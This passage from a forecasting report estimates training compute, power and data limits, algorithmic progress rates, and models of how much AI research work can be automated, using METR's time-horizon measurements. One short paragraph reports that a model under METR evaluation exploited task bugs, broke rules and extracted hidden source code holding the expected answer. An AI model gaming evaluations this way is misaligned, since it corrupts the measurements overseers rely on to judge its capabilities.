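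| | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 330,000 | 3.3 million | 33 million | 330 million |
| Power | 0.2 GW | 2.2 GW | 22 GW | 220 GW |
| Cost of the data centres | $8 billion | $84 billion | $840 billion | $8.4 trillion |
| Training tokens | 58 trillion | 180 trillion | 580 trillion | 1,800 trillion |

The costs are for building the data centres. The earlier estimate of $470 billion for a run of 10^30 FLOP covers only three months of a cluster's five-year life, but someone has to pay for the whole cluster before the run and find a use for it afterwards.

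Better chips would lower the figures in every row except the last. The run of about 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would draw about 10 GW, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI considers this feasible and sees investment as the main uncertainty. A run of 10^30 FLOP on the same chips would need about 100 GW and $2 trillion (own arithmetic). In one of Epoch AI's projections, all the world's AI data centres together draw an average of only 73 GW in 2030 (640 terawatt-hours over the year).

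The supply of chips also suggests a limit near 10^30 FLOP. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips, and that capacity was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If runs keep growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, a single run will need every chip after about five and a half years. By then, runs would be about 3,900 times as large as in 2025, or between 4 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP if the largest runs of 2025 used between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 (own arithmetic). A developer could still reach that size by training for longer or waiting for the stock of chips to grow.

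Text may run short earlier. Epoch AI estimates that there are 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text written by people, so a balanced training run of 10^28 FLOP could need more text than exists. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, if training on them helps enough. Models can also generate training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, producing 1,800 trillion tokens would take about 50 years (own arithmetic), though output has probably grown a lot since.

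Some forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow before 2030. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives around 2029 as a possible date, because either investment or chip factory capacity will reach a limit. Redwood guesses that AI chips took up about 15% of factory capacity in May 2025. Fewer than three doublings of that share would use up the rest (own arithmetic), and further growth would then depend on new factories and better chips. Redwood also expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does.

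Governments or AI companies could also restrain growth in training compute. Epoch AI counts tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from its trend. A cap on the size of runs, or a company's decision to hold back its largest run, would delay a 10^29 FLOP model without changing what such a model could do. Restraint would therefore affect the date of a run much more than the curve relating compute to the share of tasks that can be automated profitably.

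### Why raw compute has become a weaker yardstick

Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The best available models normally take about a year to improve that much.

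Compute predicts performance, but loosely. Epoch AI cites a result that training compute accounts for 45% of the variation between models' scores on GPQA, a science exam.

One reason is that developers now train models in two ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI reports that spending on the later stages of training could soon match spending on pretraining. The formula C = 6 × N × D can leave out almost all the compute used in these later stages. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated trillions of training tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

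A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain on 30 trillion tokens of text. During reinforcement learning, it then generates 20 trillion tokens while attempting problems and trains on all of them. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes 6, so this stage adds 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and nearly doubles the total (own arithmetic, with invented sizes). For this forecast, it seems best to count both kinds of training, including failed attempts. But two models with the same total could differ considerably in capability, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may not improve a model as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

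Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. A claim that a model of a given size can do a task is therefore incomplete without an inference budget. The profit test partly solves this problem, because a model that makes up for a small training run by reasoning longer also costs more per task.

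### How effective compute works

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a base year. When that gain grows by a constant factor g each year, a run of C FLOP made t years after the base year has an effective compute of

C × g^t

The difficulty is estimating g, because developers adopted better algorithms and larger runs at the same time.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

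L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the error that no model can avoid. The other terms are the errors due to a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data. The paper replaces N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which grow exponentially with the year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Because compute is proportional to N × D, a developer can reach the same loss with e^(a+b) times less compute each year. Tadepalli reports that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 (own arithmetic). People usually round the 2.7 to 3.

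Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores instead of loss. In their model,

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They first estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

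The plausible yearly gain ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives a yearly gain of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives 20. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the figure of 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It fits a line to the models that needed the least compute for their capability, and it includes gains from post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining.

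| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | Pretraining compute needed for a given performance, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 (1 to 50) | Training compute needed for a given capability, among the most capable models |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Compute needed to catch up with a capability, among the most efficient models, 2023–2025 |

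Catching up is easier than setting a record because a later developer can copy published methods and train on the answers of a stronger model, whose own compute doesn't appear in the estimate. The gain also looks larger if later models reason for longer, since some of the work has moved from training to inference. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the estimate too. When Ho and colleagues did this, their central figure rose from 6 to 9. The MIRI range may be right for the time a small developer needs to match last year's best model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

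Several other estimates are close to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3 from *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure comes from the falling price of inference and doesn't measure training.

The result also depends on the performance threshold a researcher chooses. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, on computer vision, explains that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, since early models could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard threshold, early models might have needed almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates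 by almost a factor of ten.

### Better algorithms or better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. A developer can therefore choose where the gains appear by choosing the training data.

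Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to measure separately how much model recipes and data contributed to progress. They compared published recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public datasets, from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to the much larger, better-filtered ones of 2025. Better data seemed to account for most of the progress, although they call the simplest version of that conclusion naive. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* notes that the experiment was fairly small and covered only pretraining.

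Effective compute may grow faster on benchmarks than on AI research tasks, which could distort this forecast. Data that teaches a model to answer exam questions, for example, could raise its measured capability as much as several years of compute growth would, but barely improve how well it chooses experiments.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Using a single factor g also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold. Including published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold, whereas earlier work had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

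The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times less. They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

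| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| **All together** | **3,360** |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. Tadepalli converts the remaining factor of 2.6 into a rate of only about 9% a year.

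The measured rate of progress depends on what the researcher compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger sparse transformers, whose algorithmic gain grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays twofold compared with ordinary dense transformers. Nobody discovers anything new over the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from larger runs.

The largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Despite these weaknesses, the study gives good reason to doubt that a single factor fits training runs of every size. *GATE*'s measure of effective compute also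 ignores differences between scales, which the paper lists as a limitation.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a forecaster who multiplies growth in training compute by the historical rate of algorithmic progress counts some of the benefit of scale twice. Limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because some algorithmic gains require large runs and researchers need such runs to discover them.

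### What "1,000 times more" means

Suppose a training run uses 10^27 FLOP and 2026 algorithms, and two years later a developer wants 1,000 times as much effective compute. The table shows how many FLOP the new run would need (our arithmetic).

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gain over two years | Size of the new run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| 16 | 256 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
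| 60 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

At the lowest rate, the developer needs a cluster larger than any that exists, while at the highest rate a training run smaller than Grok 4's would be enough.

When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, the measured growth in effective compute can depend on which algorithm serves as the baseline. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage over an older one is 10 at 10^27 FLOP and doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^30 FLOP the advantage is 80, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 8,000 measured against the older algorithm and 1,000 measured against the new one (own arithmetic).

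This forecast holds algorithms at their 2026 level, so a thousandfold increase means raw compute growing from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, with k at 0.168, that increase would add an estimated 1.16 units, slightly more than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using the values of k for the individual Llama families gives a range of 0.83 to 1.38 units (own arithmetic). The largest of those Llama models used less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate assumes that compute helps as much at 10^30 FLOP as it did in runs more than 25,000 times smaller.

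## Projecting the share with an S-curve in compute

A thousandfold increase in training compute might improve models about as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did, but forecasters still have to convert that gain into a share of research tasks. Most choose one or two levels of effective compute at which they think they know the share, and draw a curve through those points. They plot the share against the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase covers the same distance on the axis.

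Suppose AI could do a share f₁ of the tasks at C₁ and a share f₂ at C₂. For any C in between, a straight line gives

f = f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) × (log C − log C₁)/(log C₂ − log C₁)

An S-curve rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A forecaster who has only one point on the curve must guess the slope.

### Two guesses and a line between them

Davidson's two points, 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, rest on two guesses. The upper point is his median estimate of the compute needed to train a system that can do all the tasks, using 2020 algorithms. He gets the lower point by dividing that estimate by 10,000, his guess for the ratio between the two, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

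He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for a share of 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His evidence for the size of the gap is varied but thin:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A run of 10^27 effective FLOP, 300 times the largest of the time, would still not reach 20% | Under 10^9 |
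| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger; two more steps of that size might cover the distance | About 10^5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, which seems enough; a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute | About 10^2 |
| Partial automation of jobs | Taking over part of a job is awkward, so an AI that can do it easily may be close to doing the whole job | Smaller |
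| Length of training episodes | Some tasks may require training on episodes that last months instead of seconds | Over 10^5 |

The estimate from brain size extrapolates very far from a small correlation. As Davidson points out, it also doesn't account for AI being far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. This unevenness would widen the gap. He considers a gap anywhere from 10 to 100 million possible.

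Two points don't determine a curve, so the code of Davidson's model fills in the rest from the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, which is about 3.7 when the gap is 10,000, and divides the compute for full automation by powers of that root. The fourth power gives the compute for a share of 50%, and the seventh power gives the compute for 20%. Powers of 8.5, 9.5 and 10.5 give the compute for 10%, 5% and 0%. Straight lines connect these points (own arithmetic):

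| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute, 2020 base |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10^30 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

The line steepens as it rises, from about 9 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at the bottom to 22 at the top, and then stops at 100%. It isn't strictly an S-curve, because it doesn't flatten at the upper end.

In the model, tasks in software and hardware research have somewhat lower compute requirements for automation than tasks in the wider economy. In Davidson's example, AI might have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it could automate 20% of tasks in the economy. On the economy's curve, a 40% share takes about 14 times as much compute as a 20% share, so in this example automating 40% of research tasks takes about one-fourteenth as much compute as automating 40% of tasks in the economy (own arithmetic).

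Automation in Davidson's sense also requires enough compute to run the AI. He estimates that a system trained with 10^36 FLOP would need 10^16 FLOP a second to run, about the rated output of ten H100 chips. Replacing 3,000 researchers would then take about 30,000 chips at full rated speed, or 300,000 at 10% of that speed (own arithmetic). The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so it is plausible that this requirement rarely held automation back in his simulations. The requirement could matter more if full automation needs less than 10^28 FLOP of training compute, because the AI would then arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies.

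Plentiful chips could also reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation, by letting the AI reason for longer. Davidson thinks this could make the run 10 to 1,000 times smaller, possibly more. The upper end of the curve would move to the left, but each task would cost more.

### A straight line with a floor

The curve in *GATE* is simpler. The share stays at an initial value f₀ until effective compute reaches a threshold C₀. It then rises in a straight line to 100% at T, the compute needed for full automation:

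f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀)/(log T − log C₀)

By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's work. In orders of magnitude, the gap between the threshold C₀ and T is 0.55 of the gap between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T, although the paper also gives this fraction as 0.52. With 0.55, C₀ is 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond it adds 15 percentage points to the share (own arithmetic).

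The 10% starting share is based on the share of world output spent on computing and on an estimate of how much automation of all kinds changed American work between 1987 and 2017, neither of which has much to do with AI research. The 0.55 reflects an expectation that another decade of compute growth would let AI automate a substantial share of tasks.

Under these defaults, a run of 10^30 FLOP with 2025 algorithms automates no more than a run of 10^27, because both are below the threshold. This seems too pessimistic even for the whole economy. The base year may be partly responsible, since Cotra's estimate was for 2020 algorithms and *GATE* measures effective compute from 2025. If algorithms improved 3- to 6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, T should be 240 to 7,800 times lower. The share at 10^30 FLOP would then be between 20% and 38% instead of 10% (own arithmetic).

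### The curve as a distribution of tasks

Both curves describe how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. Korinek and Suh (2024) make this explicit in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the compute a machine needs to do each task. If the hardest task that machines can do has complexity I, the automated share is Φ(I), the fraction of tasks with complexity at or below I.

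Whether AI can ever do everything then depends on the upper end of the distribution. In the bounded case, no task is more complex than some maximum, and

Φ(I) = log I/log I_max

so the share rises in a straight line and reaches 100% when I reaches I_max. The argument for a bound is that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. In the unbounded case,

Φ(I) = 1 − I^(−λ)

and every tenfold increase in I removes the same fraction of the tasks that remain. The human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An unbounded tail can also represent tasks that people refuse to hand over, and Korinek and Suh mention those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In a laboratory, the decision to release a model might be one. Their third case mixes the two distributions, so AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail.

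In the table below, all three curves start at 20% and reach 40% after a tenfold increase. The numbers are invented.

| Increase in I | Bounded | Unbounded | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100-fold | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 1,000-fold | 80% | 66% | 73% |
| 10,000-fold | 100% | 75% | 87% |

A forecaster with data from the first two rows couldn't tell the curves apart. Even after a hundredfold increase, they differ by only 5 points, which is probably less than the error in most ratings of tasks. Korinek and Suh fit their bounded cases to a guess instead of data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had guessed when AI might match people.

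Their model gives research its own distribution, and they suggest that research tasks may be more complex on average than tasks in the wider economy. Davidson assumes the opposite. Both could be partly right, because research includes a lot of coding, which AI took over early, and some judgements about what to try next, which AI has hardly begun to make. The curve for research would then start to rise earlier than the economy's but take longer to reach the top.

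The horizontal axis of Korinek and Suh's curve measures the compute used to carry out a task, not to train the system. Applying the curve to training runs requires a further assumption about how the hardest feasible task changes as the runs grow.

### A logistic curve for AI research

METR's simplified timelines model, which Kwa wrote, applies directly to AI research. It uses a logistic function:

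f = 1/(1 + e^(−v(ln C − ln E)))

Here C is effective compute, E is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly capability turns into automation. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the automated share divided by the human-only share:

f/(1 − f) = (C/E)^v

Multiplying effective compute by 1,000 therefore multiplies the odds by 1,000^v. METR puts the share in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. A larger 1/v means slower automation. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 times as much if it is 4.2 (own arithmetic).

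Take the middle of the starting range, 37.5%. The odds are 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, a thousandfold increase multiplies the odds by 1,000^(1/2.85), or about 11.3. The new odds are 6.8, and the new share is 6.8/7.8, or 87%. The same steps give the rest of the table (own arithmetic):

| 1/v | After 10 times the compute | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
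| 4.2 | 51% | 64% | 76% |
| 2.85 | 57% | 75% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 93% | 98% |

The human-only share in the last column runs from 24% to under 2%. By Amdahl's law, staff work would speed up by factors of about 4, 8 and 61 on the three curves. Reaching 99% automation would take 2,100 times the present effective compute on the fastest curve, 2 million times on the middle one and 2 billion times on the slowest (own arithmetic).

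METR gives two reasons for using a logistic function. It is the simplest way to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1, and it implies that once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. The second reason is an intuition about research rather than a finding, and it amounts to assuming an unbounded tail like Korinek and Suh's.

The parameters are even less certain than the shape. They come from other timelines models and informal conversations. David Rein, whom METR consulted, would set 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which excludes the fastest curves. The starting share also depends on Amdahl's law, under which automating 25% or 50% of tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1.33 or 2. If tasks can partly replace one another, or if experiments hold up research, the same speed-ups imply different shares.

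METR also sees no feasible way to test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Its suggestions for estimating v include repeating trials of AI assistance over several years, counting how many things get automated each year, and giving older AI models the work that people now give to newer ones. The last could start immediately and would keep the tasks fixed while the AI model changes.

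A quick estimate of 1/v can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's index of its own research shows. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the odds of Claude leading grew at least 35-fold. Effective compute grew about 3.6-fold over those months, at METR's assumed rates of growth for software and compute. That puts 1/v at 0.36 or less (own arithmetic), and at that value a thousandfold increase in effective compute would leave practically nothing for people to do. When 1/v is measured at one standard, such as whether Claude led the work, it can be this low simply because many tasks were just short of that standard, as may have been the case at Anthropic.

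### Whether the share can reach 100%

METR's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, which METR chose as a conservative assumption. The AI Futures model's logistic curve for coding instead levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling ensures that AI automates all coding at some finite level of capability.

A general version of the curve has a ceiling K:

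f = K/(1 + (E/C)^v)

If K is above 100%, the share stops rising when it reaches 100%. Every curve in the next table starts at 37.5% and uses a 1/v of 2.85 (own arithmetic).

| Ceiling | Share after 1,000 times the compute | Increase needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | Never reached |
| 100% | 87% | Never reached |
| 101% | 88% | 2.2 million times |
| 105% | 91% | 27,000 times |

METR calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish it from a ceiling of 101%, yet the table shows that full automation takes about 80 times as much compute with a 101% ceiling. Between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP, however, the choice changes the share by only a few percentage points. It matters much more for the question of whether people will eventually become unnecessary.

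A ceiling below 100% matters more for this forecast, and it is easier to defend for the share of tasks that can be automated profitably than for the share that can technically be automated. One-off analyses and tasks with very costly errors may never be profitable to automate. They might make up 2% of payroll or 20%, and no published data narrow that range.

### Doubts about the starting point and the gap

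Compute and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson expected, but this affects his dates more than his curve, so a forecaster can still use the curve after converting the compute of today's runs to its equivalent in his base year. If algorithms have improved 3- to 6-fold a year since 2020, his best guesses give the following shares for runs with 2026 algorithms. The last column assumes that research tasks need 14 times less compute, as in his example (own arithmetic).

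| Training run | Effective compute, 2020 base | Economy | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^29.9 to 10^31.7 | 0–16% | 9–34% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 10^32.9 to 10^34.7 | 35–71% | 56–96% |

The range for research at 10^27 FLOP overlaps with the 25% to 50% that METR assumes for 2026, and it includes the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August. That is a respectable result for a guess made in 2023, but it is a weak test because the range is wide and its position depends on an illustrative remark about research.

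A forecaster can also keep a curve's slope but shift the curve sideways until it passes through today's share. This requires estimates of today's share and the slope, but not of the compute needed for full automation. The table shows the share after a thousandfold increase in training compute for several starting shares (own arithmetic).

| Share today | Davidson | *GATE* | METR, 1/v = 4.2 | METR, 1/v = 2.85 | METR, 1/v = 1.5 |
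|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 55% | 37% | 56% | 92% |
| 25% | 84% | 70% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
| 37.5% | 100% | 83% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 84% | 92% | 99% |

The starting share can matter more than the choice of curve. On the middle METR curve, the projected share rises from 56% to 92% as the starting share rises from 10% to 50%. With a starting share of 37.5%, the projected share varies only from 76% to 98% across METR's full range of slopes. The estimate of the starting share is also easier to improve, because a laboratory could measure it now with a consistent list of tasks and a fixed standard. Measuring the slope requires at least two models and some confidence that only compute changed between them.

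A more technical objection is that, when Davidson's code fills in the curve, it can make the easiest tasks automatable with less compute only because the hardest tasks need more. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks are harder than she thought, and raises the compute for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 while leaving the 20% point at 10^32. The gap between the two points widens to a factor of 10 million, and the code then moves the 10% point from 10^31.1 down to 10^30.5 (own arithmetic).

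The code's approach has some justification, since tasks spread widely in difficulty above the 20% point may well be spread widely below it too. But if judgements about research direction prove harder to automate, that is no reason to expect AI to write simple scripts any earlier. A logistic curve has a similar weakness because one slope governs both ends. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing separate slopes for the lower and upper parts, but that requires another guess. The upper slope deserves most of the attention, as the share of research tasks that can be automated is probably already well above the bottom of the curve.

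The gap also leaves out obstacles other than compute. Davidson acknowledges that his model omits data and training environments, and that a shortage of either could slow automation. A task such as choosing a laboratory's next large experiment has few examples to learn from, and each one takes months to produce a result. More compute may not help much with such tasks until someone finds another way to train for them. But a single new method could make it possible to automate many tasks at once, so that the share jumps where the curve predicts a gradual rise. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing, but puts the chance of a substantial one around the level of human ability at about 6%.

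Tasks may also change while the curve is rising, but this matters less for this forecast because it keeps the 2026 tasks and weights. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that already existed. Writing instructions for a language model, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again. Even if no brand-new tasks appear, the weights of existing tasks could still shift.

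### From the technical share to the profitable share

Most of these curves describe what AI can do and pay little or no attention to cost. Davidson's accounts for cost the most, because his definition includes profitability. But he set his two points by judging capability, and he lists the cost at which AI performs a task among the definition's weaknesses. Using his curve to forecast the profitable share would require weighting the tasks by a laboratory's payroll and resetting both points using inference bills and review times.

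*GATE* already includes a running cost. Number the tasks from i = 0 for the easiest to i = 1 for the hardest. Replacing one worker on task i takes at least

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP a year

The figure for the easiest task comes from an early neural network for recognising characters, and the figure for the hardest comes from estimates of the brain's computation. If a task needs a larger training run than any so far, the AI can make up the difference with extra inference, up to 100,000 times the minimum.

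As a rough calculation, suppose the largest training run is just big enough for half of the tasks at the minimum running cost, and a researcher costs $600,000 a year whatever the task. At the chip prices in the profit test, with chips at 10% of their rated speed, $600,000 buys about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. AI could then do 88% of the tasks by using as much inference as the model allows, but only 68% for less than a researcher costs (own arithmetic). The costs of review and undetected errors, which *GATE* leaves out, would lower the 68%.

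Korinek and Suh's distribution needs a second threshold to give the profitable share. Suppose each small task costs H when a person does it and inference costs p per FLOP. Machines are cheaper only for tasks that take fewer than H/p FLOP, so the profitable share is Φ evaluated at I or H/p, whichever is smaller. Better chips raise H/p without making AI more capable, and scarce chips lower it by raising p. Korinek and Suh's model has the same kind of limit as Tadepalli's. When machines can do ten times as much work as the available people, raising the automatable share beyond 91% adds nothing to output, and people still do some tasks that machines could do.

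METR's curve has no price in it at all. The simplest correction is to multiply it by g, the fraction of the tasks AI can do, by weight, that also pass the profit test:

profitable share = f × g

A laboratory could estimate g by running the same sample of tasks on a small and a large model and recording success rates, inference costs and review times. g probably falls as models grow, because the tasks that only a larger model can do tend to be harder and the larger model costs more per token. If g were 95% today and 80% after a thousandfold increase in compute, the profitable share on the middle curve would rise from 36% to 70%, while the technical share would rise from 37.5% to 87% (own arithmetic, with invented values of g).

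The value of g also depends on whether the laboratory must use its largest model for everything. *GATE* assumes that it must and expects this assumption to make little difference. But it could greatly change the profitable share, because an expensive model might be unprofitable for routine work that a cheaper model already does at a profit. A laboratory that trained a 10^30 FLOP model would keep its smaller models, or distil new ones from the large one, and use them for that work.

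## Projecting the share from the length of tasks

The slope of each curve in the previous section came from a guess about how quickly extra compute lets AI do more tasks. METR's time horizon can replace part of that guess with measurement. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a forecaster ranks AI research tasks by length, and AI can do all the tasks shorter than its horizon, a longer horizon means a larger share.

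### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

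p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success on a task of length T, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, on which GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 5.3 hours (confidence interval 2.8 to 12.2 hours). The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives its horizon as about 12 hours, one of the last reliable measurements on the suite. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon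 of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure such models. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of these, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the results contain little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to half, so one wrong length estimate can change the horizon by hours.

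Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR has since revised the suite, which now contains much longer tasks, but their lengths are again partly estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

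### From a horizon to a share

Tadepalli converts the horizon into a share of research work in four steps:

1. He ranks research tasks by length, the time a human expert needs.
2. He assumes that a model with horizon h can do every task up to that length and no task beyond it.
3. He weights tasks by the hours they take, so the technical share is the fraction of all research hours that go to tasks no longer than h.
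4. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the hours still to come.

For any horizon longer than a threshold h₀, these steps give

human-only share = B × (h/h₀)^(−k)

where B is the fraction of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and k describes the tail. A small k means that very long tasks take up much of the work. Doubling h multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). With Tadepalli's central value of 1.31, that is 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remains. His range for k changes this figure a lot (own arithmetic for the first and last rows):

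| k | Source of the value | Remaining work automated per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | METR's tasks longer than one hour | 30% |
| 1.31 | METR's tasks longer than four hours | 60% |
| 1.87 | Open-source developers' tasks longer than four hours | 73% |

After three doublings, 34% of the original human-only work is left at the lowest k, and 2% at the highest (own arithmetic).

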